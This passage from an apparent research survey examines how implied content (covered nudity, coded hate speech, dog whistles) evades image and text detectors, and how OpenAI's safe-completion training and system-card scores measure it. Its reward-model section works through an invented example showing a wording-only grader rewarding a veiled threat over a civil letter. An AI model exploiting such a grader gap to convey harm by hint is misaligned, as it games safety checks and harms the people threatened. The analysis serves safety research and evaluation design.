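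### Methods from 2026

Researchers have since extended erasure to newer kinds of generator, where there is still a trade-off between removal and damage. *Obliviate* (2026) applies the same negative push to autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. On one of them, an η between 2 and 3 gave the best balance, while on another, larger values erased more but badly harmed picture quality. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses a reward to train flow-matching models, a newer relative of diffusion models, to erase concepts. Whatever computes the reward therefore determines what counts as the concept during training, not only in the final test.

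*Empty SPACE* (2026) reports that the single word "nudity" was enough for its method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but that larger models responded better to more specific terms.

Nudity remains hard to remove from video. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) reports that its own method left nudity in 11.1% of cases on the generator Wan2.2-5B, compared with 18.6% for an earlier method that retrains the model and about 50% for two methods that steer the model without retraining it. The paper attributes the difficulty to the close link between nudity and the human figure, because suppressing nudity tends to distort the figure as well.

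*VisualErase* (2026) comes closest to teaching an image generator to draw a clothed version of a nude scene. Its training data for nudity is 109 pairs of images. The second image in each pair keeps the person, pose and setting of the first but adds clothes. This is a sensible way to limit damage, because the model learns to change only the clothing. But if the pose and setting were suggestive, as with a woman sprawled on an unmade bed, they stay suggestive after she is clothed.

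*VisualErase* replaces NudeNet with a model that judges whether a picture contains recognisable explicit nudity, because NudeNet often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures. The new test is better for a developer who objects only to explicit nudity, since it avoids these false alarms. But it also counts merely suggestive pictures as successes, so it doesn't distinguish them from pictures with no sexual content.

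*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tests the removal of nudity, Van Gogh's style and several objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3, but leaves out borderline cases before testing begins. It uses a prompt only if a detector found the concept in all five images that the original model generated from it. This makes the test fairer, because if the concept is missing afterward, the erasure is probably the reason. But the rule would exclude a prompt that produced a naked figure three times and a half-hidden one twice.

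### Descriptions that leave out the name

Two recent benchmarks test indirect requests more systematically. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) used EraseEval to test 11 methods on 18 concepts, including animals, painters, cartoon characters and politicians, but not nudity. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on four measures. One used prompts that named the concept, and another used prompts that a language model wrote to evoke the concept without naming it. The other two measured damage to unrelated pictures.

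The gap in scores between direct and indirect prompts was largest for artistic styles. All 11 methods scored between 0.93 and 0.98 when the prompt named the artist, but only between 0.18 and 0.58 when it described something associated with the artist instead. The method that scored 0.58 had ruined the model's other pictures, and the next best scored 0.415. For celebrities, scores on indirect prompts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, perhaps because it is harder to generate a particular face without a name.

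Fuchi and Takagi conclude that indirect wording easily brings a style back. They score a picture zero if software still detects the concept in it, and otherwise by its similarity to the picture that the original model generated from the same prompt. Their scores support the conclusion, but a low average can mean either that the style often survived or that it disappeared and much of the rest of the picture changed too.

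*EMMA*, a benchmark from the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, covers 206 concepts, including 40 artists' styles and seven kinds of NSFW content. It includes short and long descriptions that leave out the concept's name. Four native English speakers read 94 descriptions and chose the matching concept from five options. They were right 91% of the time for short descriptions and 93% for long ones.

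Readers were right only 80% of the time for styles, though, and 79% for short NSFW descriptions. If readers can't tell which artist a description refers to, a generator that draws something else may still be able to imitate that artist, so some apparent successes on indirect prompts may just be due to vague wording. The check also showed only that the descriptions imply a concept to readers. A similar panel could judge whether the generated pictures do too.

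*EMMA* also gives a reason to distrust automatic scores after erasure. It compared three classifiers with human labels of the objects in pictures. On pictures from the original model, all three agreed closely with people, scoring between 0.96 and 1 out of 1. On pictures from three erased models, their average scores fell to 0.68, 0.51 and 0.37. Some of the low recognition rates in this field may therefore come from classifiers missing objects that a person would still recognize.

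### Why style is different from nudity

Researchers can measure nudity by counting exposed body parts, but they can't count style this way because it consists of brushwork, colour, line and composition, and varies by degree. They instead measure how closely an image resembles an artist's style, using a classifier trained on artists' work, a model that compares pictures with text, or human judges.

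Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 participants five genuine works by an artist and a sixth picture, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the sixth. The artists included Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan.

| Sixth picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Genuine work by the same artist | 3.85 |
| Imitation by the original Stable Diffusion | 3.21 |
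| Genuine work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Negative prompting | 2.22 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 |
| ESD-x | 1.12 |

The rating scale has no obvious point at which an image counts as being in an artist's style. Participants weren't very sure that even genuine works were by the artist, and they rated the model's imitations slightly higher than real paintings by a similar artist. After ESD-x, the model's images looked much less like the artist's work than the similar artist's paintings did. The removal was perhaps more thorough than anyone needs, but the prompts in this test named the artist, which is the easy case in EraseEval.

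Although the test is vague, it measures what matters for implication, because participants judged what the picture conveyed to them, namely who seemed to have made it. A style is conveyed almost entirely by what is visible, since a painting can't imitate Van Gogh's brushwork while keeping it out of view. A plain photograph of sunflowers in a vase may allude to him, but it doesn't borrow his style. Nudity is different because an image can convey it without showing it, for example by covering a body with a sheet. A low score for style is therefore fairly good evidence that viewers no longer receive the unwanted content, while a low count of body parts is much weaker evidence of that.

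Artistic styles also lack clear boundaries. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove related styles such as Edvard Munch's, and whether erasing Munch's should then affect Van Gogh's. They consider this degree of control beyond current methods. Painters learn from each other, so removing every trace of one painter's style may make a model worse at reproducing others. Removing a style only when a prompt names the artist avoids most of that damage, but the model can still produce the style from a description.

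## Tests of whether software and people recognise implied content

The erasure studies relied on detectors to measure how much nudity was left. A detector can only sort pictures into the classes its developers chose, so those classes limit what any test based on it can find.

### What image detectors count

NudeNet's developer, notai-tech, lists 18 labels for it. Nine are for exposed body parts, such as breasts, buttocks and feet, seven are for covered ones, and two are for faces. There is no label for a person who is evidently naked. The nearest label for the woman under the sheet is the one for covered breasts, which would also apply if she were fully dressed. *SHIFT* (2026), another erasure study, counts all nine exposed classes, so it would count her only if one of those parts, such as an armpit or a foot, were showing.

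Companies that sell moderation software offer more labels because their customers have different rules. Hive has an "undressed" class for people who are clearly naked even though their pose, their hands or an object hides the relevant parts. This class would probably include the woman under the sheet. It excludes people in tightly wrapped bath towels, although most viewers would assume that they are naked underneath too. Another Hive class, "sexual intent", covers pictures meant to imply sexual activity, but not pictures of people who are just asleep in the same bed.

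Labels also change. AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* explains how its old "Suggestive" category was split in 2024. AWS gave swimwear and underwear their own category and renamed "Partial Nudity" to "Implied Nudity". The table shows how three pictures of a woman would probably be labelled under the written definitions.

| Label | Fully naked | Naked under a sheet | In a bikini |
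|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals | Yes | No | No |
| Hive's "female nudity" | Yes | No | No |
| Hive's "undressed" | Yes | Yes, if she is clearly naked | No |
| AWS's old "Suggestive" | No | Yes | Yes |
| AWS's "Implied Nudity" | No | Yes | No |

A researcher using AWS's old "suggestive" category would find many pictures, but couldn't tell from the label whether they showed hidden nudity or ordinary beach scenes.

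The same picture can count as a success under one label and a failure under another. After erasure with *VisualErase*, the model sometimes drew clothes on a figure and sometimes blurred the explicit parts. The study's own test passes the blurred figure because nobody can recognise any anatomy in it, but Hive's "undressed" class is meant to catch naked people whose private parts are blurred.

Some of Hive's rules depend on facts that a picture doesn't contain. Its "sexual intent" class excludes a suggestive pose if the original, unmodified picture showed no nudity. That makes sense for a cropped photograph, but a picture that an AI model generates from scratch has no original.

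Researchers have begun to include implied content in the rules for image filters. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) lists bodies intertwined under sheets as a reason to flag a picture, but exempts nudity in medical illustrations, the customs of some indigenous peoples and sumo wrestling. *SafeVision* (2025) has a class called "Sexy" that includes naked bodies with nothing exposed. The class also includes kissing and very small swimwear, so a filter could score well on it without recognising implied nudity.

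### Grades, thresholds and measurable rules

Yes-or-no labels leave no room for borderline pictures, and several recent studies use grades instead. *ASCG* (2026) has a model rate pictures as safe, partial or unsafe. It reports that these ratings match human judgment better than those of NudeNet, which can mark swimwear and sports clothing as unsafe. *ASCG* also warns that a detector may pass a picture as safe only because erasure has made it unrecognisable.

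*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses a classifier with four grades, from neutral to high, and a separate skin measure that divides the area of bare body skin by the total area of body skin, face, hair and clothes. Suppose a picture shows a woman covered by a sheet. Her bare shoulders fill 30 units of the picture, her face and hair 20, and the sheet 50. She scores 30% if the software treats the sheet as clothing and 60% if it treats the sheet as background. A swimmer might well score 80%, which would rank her above a woman whom viewers would take to be naked.

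Detectors also give a confidence score, and their users must decide how high a score counts as a detection. *SHIFT* set the threshold for NudeNet at 0.6. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) set it at 0.8 because lower thresholds produced many false alarms. The paper cautions that when a detector and a model judge disagree about a picture, they may differ only in how severe the content must be before they flag it.

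Even explicit content can be hard for software to detect. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a nudity detector on pictures hand-picked for their obvious nudity and found an overall accuracy of 68% to 73%.

Replacing a vague rule with a measurable one can raise a model's accuracy. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025), one rule forbade pictures of people in swimwear or underwear with their legs apart "in a suggestive way". A model applying this rule judged 74% of the test pictures correctly. When the researchers replaced the quoted phrase with an angle of more than 90 degrees, accuracy rose to 98%.

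The new rule is easier because it is about geometry rather than meaning. A swimmer stretching beside a pool would break it, but a plainly suggestive pose at 80 degrees would not. The 98% therefore doesn't show that the model became better at recognising suggestiveness.

### Early tests on hateful language

Researchers have tested text detectors on implied content for longer, mostly with hate speech. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) started with 4.7 million tweets from the accounts of American hate groups. They filtered out obviously explicit posts and had three crowd workers label each post in a sample of the rest. This gave 4,909 implicitly hateful posts, 933 explicitly hateful ones that the filter had missed, and 13,291 that weren't hateful.

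Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments, caught 61% of the implicitly hateful posts, and about half of the posts it flagged were not hateful. A language model that the researchers trained on their own examples caught 73%, and about a third of its flags were wrong. It missed posts such as "I like him and he's white", where the hostility comes from "and", which suggests that he is liked for being white. It also wrongly flagged harmless posts containing words like "Jew" and "Black", because those words were common in the hateful ones.

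Dog whistles are a harder test because the words are ordinary. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of 340 of them and asked GPT-3 what each one meant. Its answers contained the hidden meaning only 8.5% of the time when the prompt gave no help, and 54.3% of the time when the prompt defined a dog whistle and asked what the term "secretly" meant. At least one version of the prompt produced the hidden meaning for 80.3% of the terms, so the model often had the knowledge but didn't use it unless the prompt hinted at a hidden meaning.

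The same researchers put different words into 237 hateful sentence templates. Perspective rated the sentences less toxic when they contained dog whistles than when they named the group openly. Sentences with slurs also scored lower on average than those with the ordinary names of groups, perhaps because the software didn't recognise some slurs as referring to people.

Neither result shows whether a detector can avoid flagging innocent uses. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that the harmless meanings of many terms in their glossary may be more common than the coded ones. "Bankers", for example, usually refers to people who work in banking. For *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), Kruk, Marchini and colleagues therefore built a test of 100 sentences. Fifty contained a dog whistle, 25 used one of the same words innocently and 25 contained no such word. GPT-4, given no worked examples, judged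 85% of the sentences correctly, compared with 67% for crowd workers.

### Results for current models

The best recent evidence comes from *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether three models could detect wording that conceals its meaning in 2,000 posts collected from TikTok and Bluesky. Such wording appeared in 44.8% of the posts and ranged from odd spellings, such as "coc@!ne", to remarks that merely implied something. The models judged each post first with a few examples in the prompt, and then with a description of 11 ways of concealing meaning added.

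The published figures are averages over coded and ordinary posts. Together with the share of coded posts, they imply roughly the following results.

| Model | Coded posts caught | False alarms | Caught with the description | False alarms with the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60% | 7% | 77% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 9% | 80% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 67% | 10% | 73% | 9% |

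GPT-5.4's recall varied with how the posts concealed their meaning. Without the description, the model detected 79.5% of posts with altered spellings and 65.2% of those that relied on roundabout phrasing or contextual implication, the class closest to Grice's implicature. With the description, these figures rose to 94.0% and 76.3%. Recall for ciphers and similar codes rose much more, from 58.7% to 95.2%.

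This pattern fits the difference between disguised and implied content. A model can apply a rule to decode words written backwards or with numbers in place of letters. A general rule helps much less with hints, because each one depends on its own context. The classes are small, though, with 63 posts for ciphers and 135 for implication, and a post can belong to several.

Scores in English are also a poor guide to scores in other languages. On 800 Chinese restaurant and shop reviews, about half of them coded, GPT-5.4 was right 58% of the time without the description and 70% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 72% to 81% with it.

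These reviews came from *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026), which studied how Chinese speakers hide complaints in apparently friendly Google Maps reviews. The title refers to one such complaint, in which the Chinese words for "newspaper eat" sound like "not tasty" spoken quickly. Of the 7,744 reviews in the full collection, 900 are coded. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 92% of the coded reviews, but a third of the reviews it flagged were ordinary. GPT-5-mini detected 80% and DeepSeek V3.2 detected 79%, with somewhat fewer wrong flags.

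Coded language is far more common in the collection than in ordinary reviews. In a pilot sample of 5,391 restaurant reviews, Wan and colleagues found only 19 coded ones. If Gemini's scores apply to the whole collection, Gemini wrongly flagged about 6% of the uncoded reviews. At the same rates, it would catch 17 or 18 of the 19 coded reviews in the pilot sample and wrongly flag about 320 others.

Recent work still finds implied hate speech harder to detect than explicit hate speech. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes detectors as fairly good at explicit hatred and much worse at implied hatred, and tests whether background information about a post helps. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed impressively without training examples but struggled with sarcasm and context. It also found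 that safety training can interfere with detection, because a model may refuse to produce text resembling hate speech even when a detection method needs it to. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4o frequently misread hatred expressed through metaphor. All of these models are older than the ones Firoozfar and colleagues tested, so the gap may have narrowed.

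Whether flagging a loaded word counts as a false alarm depends partly on policy. The Annenberg School for Communication reported a comparison of moderation systems on 1.3 million artificial sentences, a minority of them neutral or positive. Some of these said that all members of a group, named by a slur, were great people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool still treated the slurs as harmful. A company might want this, since many people object to a slur in any sentence. Scoring these flags as errors assumes that the policy is to judge sentences by their meaning.

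### Understanding an implication and judging it

To flag a veiled threat, a model has to infer what the speaker meant and then determine whether the rules forbid it. It can fail at either step, or reach the right answer by accident.

In Kruk and colleagues' test, GPT-4 correctly judged whether a sentence contained a dog whistle 85% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 60% when it also had to pick out the phrase, and to 55% when it had to define it. Sometimes it had noticed a different word in the sentence that was merely provocative. A moderator who saw only its verdicts would have greatly overestimated its understanding. The crowd workers' accuracy also fell, from 67% to 47%.

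Current models can infer things that nobody has stated. In Holtzman and West's experiment, an AI reader recognised a lighthouse from a spiral staircase and a great lens, but it had been warned that there was a hidden word to find. A model that screens ordinary conversations gets no such warning. GPT-5.4's recall jumped after it read a list of ways to conceal meaning, which suggests that the warning matters a good deal.

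A model that scores well on everyday implicature may therefore still judge safety badly. A direct test would give the same model both everyday implicatures, such as Grice's reference letter, and veiled threats, such as the robbers' remark about the cashier's children. For each one, the model would say what the speaker meant and, separately, whether the remark broke a given rule. If models explained the threat correctly but still said it broke no rule, the fault would lie in how they applied the rule. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend a similar division, with one system finding concealed meanings and other models or people judging their intent and potential harm. They point out that vulnerable people also use coded language to protect themselves.

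### How far people agree

Researchers usually compare detectors with human labels, so it matters how consistent those labels are. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, allows for agreement by chance:

```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 1 means two people agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two people each call 90% of pictures safe. They would agree on 82% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.09, the agreement beyond chance, divided by 0.18, the most there could be, which gives 0.5.

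Published figures don't consistently show that people agree more about explicit content than about hints. In *Whose Values?* (2025), two of the authors labelled 200 social media posts as safe or not safe for work. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.65, although they considered the task comparatively straightforward. Their classifier agreed more closely with each author (0.70 and 0.86) than the two authors did with each other.

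Agreement on coded language can be much higher. Firoozfar and colleagues' two trained annotators reached 0.85 on whether a post contained any. Wan and colleagues' two annotators reached 0.99 on the Chinese reviews, and disagreed mostly about whether an odd phrase was code or dialect. Both pairs had studied the codes beforehand. Most of the Chinese codes also rely on sound, so an annotator who recognises the wordplay can check the answer.

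The crowd workers who labelled the *Latent Hatred* posts had less information to work with. At least two of the three agreed on 95% of posts, but all three agreed on only 46%. When other crowd workers classified the type of implicit hatred in a post, they agreed less than 30% of the time. Three research assistants did better after several training sessions, scoring between 0.55 and 0.61 on a version of kappa that measures agreement among more than two raters.

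ElSherief and colleagues don't report agreement separately for explicit and implied posts. Comparing agreement across studies doesn't isolate the effect of implication, because the content, training and instructions also differ. A controlled comparison would have the same people label explicit and implied versions of the same items.

Culture and setting also affect what people infer. Becker, Blatter and Stanevich describe antisemitic language as a continuum from open incitement to coded remarks that make sense only with the right cultural knowledge. Native speakers may disagree about whether a phrase is a euphemism, so *When Does Language Transfer Help?* (2025) uses the cautious name "potentially euphemistic terms". Sightengine's *Nudity Detection* puts pictures of a man's bare chest in a more suggestive class if he is indoors, unless he is at a pool. The company also labels the setting separately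 so that customers can apply their own standards.

### Is disagreement a mistake?

Researchers often settle disagreements between raters by majority vote or discussion. Both methods assume that one answer is correct, which is reasonable when a rater has missed something. For example, a crowd worker who doesn't know that "soy" can be an insult to liberal men will label "soy face" as harmless. If most of the other workers do the same, the majority is wrong about what the speaker conveyed, and a better-informed rater would correct it.

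Other disagreements remain even when people have all the relevant information. Two viewers may agree that a picture implies nudity but disagree about whether it is too racy for a family website. Averaging their answers would hide their agreement about what the picture implies. Chen and colleagues found that differences in tolerance made labels for unsafe pictures ambiguous, and they recommend detectors with adjustable boundaries.

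People sometimes understand the same words differently, as with Grice's remark about the friend who works in a bank. If attentive readers split 70 to 30 between two readings, training should not make them unanimous, because the split comes from the remark itself.

Researchers can partly separate the causes of disagreement between raters. They can detect carelessness by asking the same person again a week later, and they can measure how much disagreement came from ignorance by explaining the coded language to raters. Any remaining disagreement comes from different standards or real ambiguity, which researchers could distinguish by asking separate questions about meaning and acceptability.

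Dog whistles remain difficult because the people who understand them best are often those who use them. Mendelsohn and colleagues belonged to almost none of the groups whose language their glossary covers, and they note that members of those groups have little reason to help.

### How an overall score hides a failure

Suppose a company tests a detector on 1,000 unwanted items, 900 explicit and 100 implied. The detector catches 98% of the explicit items and 40% of the implied ones.

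| Items | Number | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 900 | 882 | 18 |
| Implied | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 922 | 78 |

The detector has an overall recall of 92.2%, but it misses most of the implied items, which account for 60 of its 78 misses. Overall recall would still be 88.2% if it missed every implied item.

Overall recall also depends on the mix of explicit and implied items. If the company trained its model to avoid explicit content, the remaining unwanted items might be 100 explicit and 900 implied. The same detector would then catch 98 of the explicit items and 360 of the implied ones, and its recall would fall to 45.8%.

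Reporting the two groups separately avoids this problem if each group is large enough. With only 100 implied items, a measured recall of 40% could reflect a true figure between about 30% and 50%. Using more than two groups would be better still, but a single scale from mild to explicit would confuse how much a picture shows with how clearly it implies something. A picture of a naked woman behind a towel shows very little but leaves hardly any doubt that she is naked. Researchers could score what is visible and what viewers infer separately.

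Recall for implied items means little unless the detector is also tested on matching innocent ones. If it flags 40% of pictures of women naked under sheets and 38% of pictures of women in strapless dresses, it is reacting to bare shoulders. The innocent items should therefore share as much as possible with the unwanted ones, as the goodnight version of Anna and Tom's evening does with the closed-door version. *D-Scope* (2026) included 40 pictures of swimwear, sports clothes and bare limbs for this reason. *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (2026) does something similar for text. It has GPT-4o classify a phrase as euphemistic or literal in a particular sentence. For example, "passed on" is a euphemism in "his father passed on" but not in "he passed on a message".

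*D-Scope* also discarded the pictures that its raters called uncertain. These were few, because its prompts asked for people who were either nude or not. In a test of implied content, the uncertain pictures are among the most informative, and discarding them would make a detector look better than it is.

Researchers should ask raters what they understood before asking whether an item is acceptable. The first question should be neutral, such as "What is this person wearing?", because "Does this picture imply nudity?" suggests an answer. *Latent Hatred* offers a precedent, since two annotators wrote down in their own words which group each implicitly hateful post targeted and what it implied. For a picture, researchers could then report the share of viewers who mentioned nakedness unprompted. A majority vote would hide that share, giving the same label to a picture that 95 of 100 viewers thought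 showed a naked person and to one that 55 did. Missing the first picture would be a worse error for a detector, because many viewers didn't see a naked person in the second either.

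## Experiments with training that judges what an answer conveys

If a detector misses veiled threats, training with it can't teach a model to stop making them and may even reward them. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method called safe-completion training, which grades what an answer contains rather than only whether the model was right to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and compares it with the refusal training it replaced.

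### What safe-completion training replaced

Earlier OpenAI models learned to answer harmless requests in full and refuse the rest. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained to refuse, answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when it was worded more bluntly, though the information was equally dangerous in both cases. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the request read like an engineering problem. It recommended professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

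OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old test was whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, which OpenAI calls meaningful facilitation. Someone who asks which strategies work best for car thieves can now get a broad overview of commonly known methods. If a user announces a plan to hurt people, the model should still refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

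This is a rule on effect, so in principle it covers hints as well as explicit instructions.

### How the training works

The training has two stages. The first builds on deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for o1 and o3. OpenAI adds to each training prompt the written policy for the relevant category, such as erotica or privacy, and an instruction to consult it. A reasoning model then writes its reasoning and an answer, and a second model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer, so it has to learn the policy instead of looking it up.

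Under deliberative alignment, the model's added instruction was to decide whether to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training instead lets the model answer in full, give general guidance without the operational detail, or decline with a short reason and some alternatives.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation, with values in between for borderline violations of low severity. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked. It can also be high if the answer serves the user's interests in another way, for example through useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product of the two:

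```
reward = helpfulness × safety
```

An answer therefore gets no reward if it is dangerous, however helpful, or if it is useless, however safe. A bare "I can't help with that" thus gets hardly more reward than a serious violation, which pushes the model to offer more than an apology.

### How the grader decides what the model learns

A user might ask for a letter that will scare a neighbour into dropping a complaint. The model could write a friendly note with a compliment about the neighbour's dog and a remark about how easily dogs go missing, or a civil letter with an offer to talk about the complaint. The note is closer to what the user wanted, so its helpfulness score is 0.9 and the letter's is 0.5. These scores and the safety scores in the table are invented.

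| Answer | Grader | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note about the dog | Checks only the wording | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Note about the dog | Judges the meaning | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Civil letter | Either | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Training favours the veiled threat when the grader checks only wording. Replacing that grader with one that judges meaning, and changing nothing else, makes training favour the civil letter.

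A grader that checks only wording is worse here than a plain penalty on explicit content. According to the penalty formula, a penalty alone doesn't change how common hints are relative to unrelated answers. A reward for helpfulness favours hints over unrelated answers, because hints are closer to what the user asked for.

The grader also has to score the hint low enough on safety. The note earns less reward than the letter only if its safety score is below about 0.56 (0.5 divided by 0.9). A grader that detected the threat but scored it 0.6 as a borderline case would give the note a reward of 0.54, slightly more than the letter's. This could easily happen, since a polite threat looks milder than an open one and the middle of the scale is meant for mild violations.

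The incentive to hint also depends on the quality of the harmless alternative. If the best harmless letter had a helpfulness of only 0.1, the note would score higher, 0.18 to 0.10, even if the grader detected its hint. A developer can discourage hints either by grading them more strictly or by teaching the model to write better alternatives. For content that nobody should ever produce, only a safety score of exactly zero removes the incentive.

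OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed a steamy scene in a love story between adults if it had no graphic detail, so a grader that applied them correctly would give such a scene a safety score of 1. A grader needs to understand a hint and know whether the policy allows what the hint conveys.

Yuan and colleagues' main results don't show how OpenAI's safety grader treats hints. The grader scores answers against a written policy, so it can miss a hint if the policy doesn't cover implication or if the grader fails to recognize what the answer implies. GPT-5.4's results on implied meaning in social media posts suggest that the second failure is a real possibility. To find out how much this matters, a developer could train two copies of a model with the same prompts and helpfulness scores, one with a safety grader told to judge wording and the other with a grader told to judge meaning, and then ask people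 what each model's answers convey.

### Results against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair consisted of two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, released products that differ in many other ways. The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, generated four answers to each, and had a reasoning model grade the answers. The same model classed each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use (the user's intent was unclear).

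In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety on other prompts stayed about the same, except for a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones.

The largest gain in helpfulness was on malicious prompts, where the controlled model improved by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Much of this gain comes from how the scale treats refusals. A flat refusal scores 1, advice about safety scores 2, and a reply with concrete, suitable alternatives can score 3. The model therefore got credit for saying something useful while declining, as OpenAI had trained it to do. The average excludes unsafe answers, so harmful help did not raise it.

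Human reviewers generally agreed with the automatic grader. Three to five of them judged each comparison in a set of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written which answer. OpenAI didn't show them its policy, so they used their own ideas of what was dangerous.

| Models compared | Training | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
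| Controlled pair | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

These reviewers could mark down an answer for what it implied, so the human test is more relevant to implied content than the automatic one. But the human test covered only illicit behaviour, where the main worry is usable information, and not hate or erotica.

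Safe-completion training also made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, Yuan and colleagues rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. They say that models trained this way fail "softer", with less detail that a person could act on. Some of these milder failures could be hints, but the published results sort answers by topic, intent and severity, not by whether they stated something or implied it.

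*ALTSTEER* (2026) does not change which requests a model refuses, but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to the reply users get when it refuses. This could make refusals more bearable, but the longer reply also gives the model more room to allude to what it has just declined to provide, so the reply itself still needs grading.

### Scores in OpenAI's system cards

In August 2026, OpenAI included tests for teenage users for the first time in a system card, the report on safety tests that it publishes with most of its models. *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives these scores for two new models, Sol for paying users and Luna for free users, and for the model they replaced.

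| Teen test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |

Each score is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policy for teenagers. Luna scored 0.984 on the sexual-content test, so 1.6% of its answers broke the policy. OpenAI builds these tests from difficult real cases, including ones that earlier models handled badly, so the failure rate in everyday use should be much lower.

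The scores don't separate implied content from explicit content. The policy also bans non-graphic romantic roleplay, so a grader who applied it properly would fail some answers for what they suggest. But a model whose failures were all graphic could get the same 0.984 as one whose failures were all flirtatious.

For adults, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.914 on sexual content, down from 0.970 for the previous model. OpenAI responded by adding a safeguard outside the model, meant to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. It would presumably let through a scene that implies sex without describing it.

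In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) renamed the measure "safe completion rate" and extended it to the model's actions as well as its words. The name is a little misleading because the rate doesn't measure helpfulness. A flat refusal counts as a success because it breaks no policy, although it would get almost no reward in safe-completion training. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six teen categories.

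OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent, though the whole conversation may. Astra did considerably better than the earlier model at noticing the danger and calming things down. This tests whether a model understands what a user implies. That skill would help a model recognise its own hints, but the test doesn't measure whether it avoids them.

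The next card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), came out on 7 October. According to *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), results got worse on self-harm, gore and sexual content. The article also reports that Luna's teen score for emotional reliance fell from 0.927 to 0.734, which means the share of unacceptable answers rose from about 7% to about 27%.

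Of the categories tested, emotional reliance depends least on forbidden words. A chatbot can encourage a lonely teenager to depend on it through warmth and flattery alone, without a sentence that a filter would catch. The drop shows that a newer model can do worse at a test of this kind. It doesn't prove that implied content is harder to train away, since sexual content and gore got worse too. OpenAI has since changed its models again. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a further update to Luna on 29 October, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November.

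Outside testing by the Youth AI Safety Institute also found mixed results. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched the teen version in August 2026. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay after the launch, but other protections failed, and some got worse. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no alerts reached the parents' accounts. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. Its favourable finding covers only explicit roleplay, the easiest kind to recognise, so it doesn't show that the ban on non-graphic romance works.

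### Training on reasons

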